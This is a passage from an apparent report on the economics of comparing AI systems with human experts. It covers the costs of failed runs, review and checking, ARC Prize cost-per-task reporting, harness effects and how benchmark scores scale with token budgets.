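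The machine's cost should also include failed runs. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of the human's pay, but that figure leaves out the failures. If half of all runs fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the cost per success doubles. Failed runs can also cost more than successful ones, because a stuck agent may continue until it reaches its limit. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, warns that a report understates the cost of failure if it scores a timed-out run as zero without reporting what the run cost.

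Some computation happens before the scored run. Emadi examines a study by Snell and colleagues that adjusted the method to each question's difficulty and reported the same accuracy with up to four times less computation. They did not count the 2,048 sample answers they generated per question to estimate difficulty. Their largest search budget was 256 samples, so the uncounted step was at least eight times as large as the search.

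In AI research tasks, both the human and the machine also need chips to run experiments. Seven such tasks in METR's study used about 2,000 H100-hours. Suppose labour costs $1,000 for the human and $100 for the machine, and each uses $500 of chip time. The totals are then $1,500 and $600, so the machine's tenfold cost advantage on labour falls to 2.5 times overall. If the machine runs more experiments than the human, its advantage shrinks further.

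### Training cost and education

The more tasks a model does, the less its training adds to the cost of each one. If training costs $1 billion and running the model costs $5 per task, the total cost per task is $1,005 over a million tasks and $6 over a billion. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, found a similar effect in computer vision, where AI interprets images. When each company pays for its own system, automation is worthwhile for tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for work such systems could do. That percentage rises sharply when all companies use one shared service.

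A person's education is also an upfront cost, but it can't be spread as widely because a person can't be copied the way a model can. If schooling and professional training cost $400,000 and the person works 80,000 hours, education adds $5 to the cost of each hour. Wages already cover some of this, since skilled workers earn more, and token prices may cover some of the cost of training a model. Comparing a wage alone with a token price plus a separate training charge could therefore count some of the training cost twice, while counting education at most once.

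Emadi says testers can leave out the shared cost of training when deciding whether to use an existing model and include it when comparing whole technologies, as long as they report the two figures separately. A generality threshold should leave it out, because the developer has already spent the money and the threshold concerns what the finished model can do. If testers included it, a new model could fail because its training cost was divided among few users, then pass a year later with no change in its abilities.

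Testers should count the cost of preparing for the test itself. If a developer spends $1 million tuning a model or harness for a 200-task benchmark, that adds $5,000 per task. Testers should also count any paid practice for the human participants.

### What review and rework do to the machine's advantage

GDPval shows how much human review can change a comparison of speed and cost. In 2025, GPT-5 produced a draft 90 times faster and 474 times more cheaply than an expert, which works out to about 4.5 minutes and 76 cents. But reviewing a draft took another expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86. In blind comparisons with the experts' work, graders preferred GPT-5's draft 39% of the time.

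Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the expected cost when an expert gets one draft from the model, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. That cost is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the model's cost, R is the cost of review, H is the human's cost and w is the share of drafts that win. For GPT-5, this is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307, compared with $361 for the expert alone. They also considered an expert who keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough.

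| Compared with the expert working alone | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that win | 12.5% | 29.1% | 35.2% | 39.0% |
| Times cheaper, draft alone | 5,172 | 1,265 | 480 | 474 |
| Times cheaper, one try | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| Times cheaper, repeated tries | 0.53 | 1.22 | 1.47 | 1.63 |
| Times faster, draft alone | 327 | 186 | 161 | 90 |
| Times faster, one try | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.12 |
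| Times faster, repeated tries | 0.46 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.39 |

A figure below 1 means that using the model was slower or more expensive than the expert working alone. GPT-4o was by far the cheapest model per draft, yet it was the only one that raised the cost of the work, because most of its drafts lost to human work and the expert still had to review them.

The formula also gives the most a model's draft can cost and still save money, which is wH − R. For GPT-5 this is 0.39 × $361 − $86, or about $55, some 70 times the actual cost. If a model wins less than 24% of the time, using it loses money even when its drafts are free.

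Several assumptions in this calculation count against the models. It treats a tie as a failure and assumes that the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, though other experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar". The calculation also leaves out the review that an expert's own work would often need. Other assumptions favour the models, namely that reviewers catch every error and that catastrophic errors, which made up about 3% of GPT-5's failures, cost no more than others.

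*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a range instead of the assumption about redoing drafts. If fixing a losing draft takes anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, GPT-5 makes the expert between 1.12 and 3.56 times faster. At the upper limit, the work is also about 4.2 times cheaper. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a newer one that won 80% of comparisons at the same price would make the work about 2.3 times cheaper with one try. As long as every draft needs a 109-minute review, better drafts can't raise the saving much beyond a factor of four.

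### When checking is worth its cost

Skipping the review saves money at first, but somebody may later have to pay for the errors. Lijo recalculates an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Those working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The GPT-4 group saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if an error took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

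Lijo also derives the error rate above which checking saves time. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, fixing it takes R minutes and missing it adds c minutes of work later, the rate is κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, it is about 0.85%. A report could leave out the time spent checking if the machine's error rate is lower than that. But showing this with 95% confidence would require checking 352 drafts in a row, on the same kind of task, without finding an error.

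AI can do some of the checking, but that also costs money. In Lijo's experiment, one Claude model checked financial summaries drafted by another. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but the prompt put the rate at 3%, the checker looked up far fewer figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the summaries. With the true rate in the prompt, it missed none. In a separate comparison, drafting with a cheap model and reviewing the drafts cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the summaries alone, and no errors remained in either set of summaries.

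When a system generates several answers, the machine's cost should include choosing among them. Emadi gives an invented example with a budget of 12 units, in which each answer costs one unit and has a 20% chance of being right. A cheap selector leaves enough for ten answers and returns a correct one 58% of the time. A better, more expensive selector leaves enough for only six answers but returns a correct one 70% of the time. If a person does the selecting, the machine's cost should include that person's pay.

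Whether to count the cost of a final human check depends on what the rule is for. Employers pay for checking, so a test of whether AI can replace workers should count it for both the human and the machine. A cap on misuse should count only the checks an attacker would need. For example, an attacker who finds out immediately whether a password works doesn't need an expert reviewer.

### One run, several bills

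Suppose the invented expert, who charges $100 an hour, needs three hours for a larger task. A system costs $90 a run and succeeds at the same task half the time. Another expert needs an hour to check each result. If the employer repeats failed runs until one succeeds, the average cost of a solved task depends on which of these expenses are counted.

| Included in the machine's bill | Cost per solved task | Compared with the expert's $300 |
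|---|---|---|
| The successful run | $90 | Cheaper |
| The successful run and an hour of checking | $190 | Cheaper |
| All runs, including failures | $180 | Cheaper |
| All runs and an hour of checking for each | $380 | Dearer |

The conclusion changes only when both additions are made, because the employer also has to pay for checking the failures. Leaving out the cost of checking would be fair only if a cheap automatic test could detect the failed runs.

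Counting failures and checks only for the machine would wrongly make the expert look cheaper. If the expert succeeds on 75% of attempts, each solved task costs $400, and the machine is cheaper again at $380. If the expert's work also needs an hour of checking, the human cost rises to about $533 per solved task.

### What a report must disclose

Emadi proposes a standard record of how a system produced its score, covering what it was allowed to use, what it actually used and what the costs leave out. For a comparison with people, others can redo the sum only if the report gives:

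- how the testers found and paid the people, and what experience and background knowledge they had
- the time and result of every human attempt, including failures, and the method of averaging
- the hourly rate used in the comparison and what it covers
- the model, harness, test date and prices, with separate counts of new, cached and output tokens
- the cost and result of every machine run, including timeouts and discarded answers
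- chip time for experiments on both sides, and any tuning or practice for the test
- the minutes people spent instructing the machine, choosing between its answers and checking them, and the same for work on the human side
- every cost left out, with a range if the exact figure is unknown

Readers can use the ranges to check whether the missing costs could change the result. Emadi's test applies when both sides meet the same quality standard. The side that looks cheaper is still cheaper unless its missing costs exceed the other side's by at least the reported saving.

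In the example, a report that included failed runs but no checking would put the machine at $180 and the expert at $300. Checking adds $200 per solved task to the machine's cost, bringing it to $380 and making the expert cheaper. If the report had also left out $100 for the expert's failures, the expert's full cost would be $400, and the machine would still be cheaper.

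## How the ARC Prize reports cost per task

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that defines AGI partly by efficiency, publishes the cost of its test runs along with the scores. On each of its three benchmarks, AI has gone from failing nearly every task to scoring above 95%. The early successes were very expensive. Costs soon fell sharply, but the size of the drop depends on how ARC Prize counts them.

### Two sets of puzzles and a set of games

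ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

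ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels.

ARC Prize describes all its tasks as solvable by humans, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two people solved every puzzle in the final set. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still qualify. The human score of 100% therefore combines the results of a group, and an AI that scores 90% could be below the group's score but well above most of its members' scores.

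### How ARC Prize prices a run

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Each line connects one model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The lines usually flatten as the model thinks for longer.

ARC Prize calculates the cost from the provider's public price per token, not what the provider spends internally. It runs each test only once, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

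ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than that. A hidden set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so the limit averages about $83 per task. If a system doesn't finish, ARC Prize marks the remaining tasks as wrong.

ARC Prize has gone over its own limit. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded it on ARC-AGI-3, according to the announcement reposted in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and ARC Prize then planned a separate cap for each game. It later published twelve runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that each cost more than $10,000, with the most expensive at $49,791. Astra's best run scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. If ARC Prize had stopped that run at $10,000, and every game had cost the same, Astra would have finished about half of the games and scored roughly 53%. A drafter who sets a cap also has to decide whether testers must stop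 when they reach it.

ARC Prize reports that it paid human testers of ARC-AGI-3 $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They tried about nine games per session, so each game cost about $12.78 if the player failed and $17.78 if the player completed it.

ARC Prize also suggests a much lower figure based on the energy the brain uses, which it regards as a closer match for the cost of AI because most of the fee pays for people's time and willingness to take part. At ordinary electricity prices, that energy costs about 0.067 cents a game. This makes the human look about 19,000 times cheaper than the fee does, but it compares the brain's electricity alone with a token price that covers far more than electricity. An equal-cost rule should use the fee, because nobody can hire a person for the price of the electricity.

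### OpenAI's o3 at two budgets

Costly attempts at ARC-AGI-1 began before o3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a June 2024 entry by Ryan Greenblatt that scored 43% at a cost of $40,000. It used a language model to write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. Six months later, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% for $2,900 with a method that also generated many programs and improved the best ones.

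In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize put the cost of the smaller run at about $20 a puzzle, which implies about $3,400 a puzzle for the larger one. Reporting only the 87.5% would leave out that the smaller run came within 12 percentage points of it for less than 1% of the estimated cost.

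These costs were guesses, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. A few months later, ARC Prize decided that the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was a better guide. *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* (BusinessGhana) reports that this raised ARC Prize's estimate for the larger run to perhaps $30,000 a puzzle. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, called the new figure "still a proxy". O1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1, whose price fits the earlier estimate, so the estimated cost of o3 rose about tenfold even though the run was the same.

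Some reports mixed old and new estimates. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* gives $200 a puzzle for the smaller run and $3,400 for the larger one, along with the ratio of 172 between their compute. At that ratio, the larger run would cost $34,400 a puzzle if the smaller one cost $200. The $200 evidently came from o1-pro's price and the $3,400 from the earlier estimate. Reporting the number of tokens as well as the dollars would have let readers notice the mismatch and recalculate both costs.

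In December 2025, ARC Prize announced that the cost of such a score had fallen 390-fold in a year. It compared o3's larger run, which it now put at about $4,500 a puzzle, with a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro that scored 90.5% for about $12 a puzzle. Under other estimates of o3's cost, the fall would be about 280-fold (from $3,400 a puzzle) or 2,500-fold (from $30,000).

GPT-5.2 Pro was cheaper mainly because it didn't need a thousand parallel attempts at each puzzle. O3's $4,500 per puzzle covered 1,024 attempts, or about $4.40 each, which is less than GPT-5.2 Pro's whole cost per puzzle. O3's smaller run cost between $20 and $200 a puzzle, depending on the price used. From that run to GPT-5.2 Pro's, the cost fell by a factor of between about 2 and 17 while the score rose by 15 points. This is still fast progress, but a forecaster who assumed that the price of any given AI ability falls 390-fold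 each year would be relying on one unusually wasteful run.

### A contest on fixed hardware

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest on the platform Kaggle, where cost estimates matter less because every team gets the same machines. Entries run offline, so they can't call a commercial model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives the limits for the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest as four Nvidia L4 chips for twelve hours. The 2025 contest had the same limits.

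On that hardware, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the grand prize target of 85%. Neither a bigger budget nor a different price for o1-pro can explain the rise, so it is better evidence of improving efficiency than the 390-fold figure.

An older version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 per entry for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each. But entries have to solve two hidden sets with 240 puzzles in total, which lowers the figure to about 21 cents per puzzle, close to the 20 cents that ARC Prize reported for the 2025 winner.

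| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq, a start-up that builds harnesses for other companies' models | 54% | $30 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% | About $0.20, if the hardware costs the same |

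The December 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 and Poetiq come from ARC Prize's analysis of that year's results. The best score then cost 150 times as much per puzzle as the contest winner's. A year later, a contest entry scored far higher than Poetiq had, at less than a hundredth of the cost. The contest and the tests of commercial models use different hidden puzzles, but ARC Prize describes the sets as closely matched in difficulty.

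ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-3 testers about $77 an hour. At that rate, 300 seconds of a person's time costs about $6.40, so the 2026 winner would easily meet the cost condition of an equal-cost rule. Whether it outperforms people depends on which people it is compared with. It scores lower than the group that solved every puzzle, but The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) already described a 75% score on the public puzzles as well beyond human level.

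Fixed hardware doesn't limit what teams spend before the contest starts. Frieder's system, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, used an open model with 176 billion weights. To fit it onto the contest hardware, he removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at lower precision and trained the result to recover what it had lost. He also trained a small helper model to speed up the main model's output. The 20 cents a puzzle excludes the cost of this work and of building the original model. ARC Prize's rules for verifying other open-source entries explicitly allow unlimited spending on pre-training.

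At the low end of the cost range, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time. The score is low, but it shows how much of a benchmark can be solved for almost no money. Testers can use that to tell which of an expensive system's successes needed the expense.

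### Scoring games by the number of actions

On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize scores a system on both whether it finishes a game and how many actions it needs compared with people. An action is a move such as pressing a button or selecting a square. About 500 members of the public played the games. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

Under the rules ARC Prize used at launch, an AI's score for a completed level was the square of the number of actions people needed divided by the number the AI needed, or (human actions / AI actions)^2. If people needed 40 actions and the AI needed 80, the AI got (40/80)^2, or 25% of the credit. If it needed 400, it got 1%. An AI that tried moves at random until something worked would therefore score close to zero even if it eventually won. Any rule that caps the budget needs a similar safeguard against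 blind guessing.

The baseline leaves out people who gave up, which is the same flaw that METR's human times have. From ARC Prize's records of the games, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%. By that estimate, an AI that scored 60% would beat the average tester, even though the scale makes it look as if humans score 100%.

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.8 then reached about 1.5% for roughly $10,000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

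### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was due more to the harness than to the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

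OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The other, called compaction, summarized a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens. It thought less before each action because it no longer had to start its reasoning over.

OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from a higher score, but it used the same settings as in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, so they are closer to what customers get. ARC Prize used a simpler harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions and make their weaknesses easier to see. Chollet replied that different settings for different providers are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5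 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
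| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The best result in the Standard harness was 62.7% for $26,098, while the Provider Adapter harness produced 99.9% for $18,817. Astra did much better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

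Under a legal spending cap of $20,000 for the whole test, Astra would qualify as near-perfect in one harness but might not finish the games in the other. Testers who want to know what a model can do within a budget should therefore use the best harness available. Running every model in the same minimal harness is still useful for ranking them.

### Why more reasoning cost less

Astra's cost mostly fell as reasoning effort increased, although more effort normally uses more tokens and so costs more. From no effort to maximum effort, the cost fell by 48% in the Standard harness and by 26% in the Provider Adapter harness.

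ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but the likely reason is that a model that thinks more needs fewer actions. Each action requires another request to the model, which must process the record of the game again. Suppose one model takes 400 actions at 50 cents each, while another thinks more and takes 150 actions at 90 cents each. The first costs $200 in total and the second $135. Failures probably add to the difference, since a model that never works out the rules can keep making useless moves until the harness stops it.

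Poetiq used GPT-5.2 at two effort levels on ARC-AGI-2 and thought the higher one was probably cheaper per puzzle because the model reached correct answers sooner.

The pattern has exceptions. In the Standard harness, low effort scored only half as much as no effort, and medium effort cost more than low. Each level was run only once, so nobody can tell how much of these differences, or of the gap between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at maximum, is due to chance.

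Astra's lowest effort setting cost more and scored worse than a higher one, so testers can't rely on the effort setting to limit spending. Tests of a capped-budget rule have to record the money actually spent and include the highest effort setting, even when the cap looks too low for it.

### The scores in December 2026

By early December 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten releases at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so scores on that test no longer separated the leading models. GPT-6.2 scored highest on the other two tests, with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Some models did well on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles but very badly on ARC-AGI-3's games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games, so success on one kind of unfamiliar task doesn't guarantee success on another.

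ARC Prize's results page gives one score per test for each release, without the cost or the harness. Faisal's article on the December contest results includes scores from the Standard harness, which are much lower.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score on the results page | Score in the Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

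The order of the top two models depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the results page but 11 points behind it in the Standard harness. The results page does not meet Chollet's condition because it does not label the harness, though other ARC Prize pages do.

Each entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest had nine hours on a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 chip. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness. The contest uses different hidden games and lets teams build their own harnesses, so the higher score doesn't mean Tufa Labs had a better model. But it suggests that a well-designed harness can help a model score well on very limited hardware.

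### Prices change, and actions are not dollars

A cost in dollars is accurate only for prices on the day of the test. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November at prices 20% below GPT-6 Astra's, with cached input down further, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At the new prices, the tokens in GPT-6 Astra's $18,817 run would cost between about $7,500 and $15,100, depending on how many were cached. If cached input made up more than about two thirds of the original bill, the run would now cost less than ARC Prize's $10,000 limit. Artificial Analysis also found that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' own set of tests at about 15% of the cost per task.

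An action count doesn't change with prices. It is also the right measure where each trial is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory experiment, because it shows how much a system can learn from a few tries. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

Astra can think for any length of time between actions, and only the dollar cost reflects this. In another harness, which let it run its own code, it wrote software models of the games, as well as programs to search for good moves. A system can try thousands of moves in such a model without taking any counted actions. ARC Prize's human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

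The human payments show how far the two measures can diverge. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would have paid people to complete about 1,058 games at $17.78 each. If the test had 50 games, Astra would have cost about $376 a game, or 21 times the payment for a game completed by a person. Astra would then count as outperforming people under a capped-budget rule with a cap of $400 a game, but not under an equal-cost rule, however few actions it needed.

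## Measuring how the score rises with spending

All three budget rules depend on what the machine scores at some level of spending. Testers therefore need its spending curve, which gives the score it reaches for each amount of money, tokens or time. Published results rarely include enough information to draw one. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources describing how others had run the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 didn't report a token limit and 57 didn't report a cost limit. Readers of those sources can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability or ran out of budget.

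### How extra computation raises a score

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes sequential scaling, where a model works longer on one attempt, from parallel scaling, where it makes several separate attempts.

The simplest sequential method is longer reasoning before the answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord compares this to giving an employee 100 minutes to write a report instead of 10, which leaves time to criticise a draft and rewrite it. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which two models had to reason for set lengths. Accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited from up to about 8,000. But beyond 12,000 tokens, more reasoning made results worse on average. Ord says that each tenfold increase in reasoning length requires a lot of extra training to keep the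 model coherent, so a tester can't simply make an old model reason for longer.

Tools let a model gain information as well as think. It can run a program, read the error message and fix the mistake, continuing like this for hundreds of turns. Eventually the record becomes too long for the model to process at once. Compaction, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol in the ARC games, summarizes the record so the work can continue. McFadyen and colleagues had the harness do this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, which made runs of many millions of tokens possible.

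A tester can also let the model submit an answer, reconsider and submit again. In the same study, further submissions raised average scores by 6 points on a mathematics benchmark and by 17 points on a set of expert questions. Almost all of the mathematics gain came within three submissions, while reaching 90% of the gain on the expert questions took 12 or 13.

In parallel attempts, several copies of the model each start the task from scratch. This helps when an early mistake would have ruined a single long attempt, but a person or program then has to choose among the answers.

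### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the formula used earlier for an attacker. With p = 5%, the results are:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A system that fails nearly every attempt can therefore score well for 50 times the money. But the calculation is only right if the attempts are independent and p is the same for every task. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula gives an upper limit when tasks differ in difficulty and p is the average. Suppose the model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and the other half never. The average is still 5%, but 50 attempts solve only about 50% of the tasks, not 92%, because more attempts don't help with tasks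 the model can never solve.

Testers should therefore measure success task by task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the standard method. The tester runs n attempts at a task and counts the correct ones, c. If k of the n attempts are picked at random, with k well below n, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of ten attempts are correct, the chance for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average of these chances over all tasks.

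That score still counts a task as solved when any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. As in Emadi's example of the two selectors, the user benefits only if the system picks a correct answer. If 50 attempts include a correct answer for 92% of tasks and the selector picks it in 60% of those cases, the user gets a correct answer for about 55% of tasks.

Voting, which picks the most common answer, doesn't always solve this. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer will appear about 300 times in 1,000 attempts, but the wrong one will almost certainly win the vote. Bay and Yearick found that voting gains little after a few dozen attempts. Some fields have a better way to choose an answer, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for formal mathematics, but most don't.

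### Seven benchmarks with very large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest test of how these methods work together. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of jobs on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects
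- the hard part of HealthBench, which tests answers in medical conversations.

Adding earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the total to twelve models, released between April 2025 and April 2026. The caps ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

On the five main benchmarks, each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs, the harness reported after each submission whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other five, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 times, but the run ended if it kept submitting essentially the same answer.

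The table compares scores at the cap with scores at the budget other evaluators typically use. The last column shows the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
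| TerminalBench | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little, but its cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget, and it gained more per tenfold increase in budget than Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench's score hardly moved, even though its cap was about 600 times the typical budget. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the typical budgets count only the model's output while the caps also count what it reads, so the real budget increases were smaller than the table shows.

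The averages also hide large differences between models. McFadyen and colleagues give the FrontierMath gain as 11.7 ± 11.0 points. With only 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points, so this figure is a rough guide at best.

They suggest that extra tokens help where a model can use them to search, revise or check its work. Much of HealthBench may depend on what the model already knows. They also say the harness or the AI grader may have held the scores down.

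### When a curve counts as flat

To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

slope = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log10(2), which is about 0.3, converts it to points per tenfold increase in spending. They treat a curve as flat if this slope is below 1 point, so the last doubling must have added less than about 0.3 points.

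By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the larger cybersecurity benchmark at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. A model can level off at any score. On the second cybersecurity benchmark, the oldest model did so at a low score and the newest at a high one.

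The test is very sensitive to single runs. Five runs on each of 12 FrontierMath problems make 60 runs, so one run that first succeeds in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and produces a slope of 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and 500 runs, one late success gives a slope of 0.7, which counts as flat, but two give 1.3, which is too steep to count as flat. Testers should report the number of late successes along with the slope.

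A curve can also flatten because the system stops before using its full budget. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of them the agent quit on its own, typically after using about a third of its time. These early exits accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the average curve. Many of the agents that quit could have scored higher, since comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points.

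Something similar may have happened on SWE-Bench Pro. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 8% used up their tokens, so for most runs a cap of 30 million or 300 million tokens would have made no difference. The small gain therefore doesn't show what the models could do if a better harness made them try something new.

Splitting the same number of tokens among several attempts can raise the score after longer attempts stop helping. On HealthBench, longer single attempts added almost nothing, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the budget among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A user would get this full gain only with a method that always picked the best of the ten answers. Splitting the budget added 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro,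 where each attempt needs many tokens to make progress.

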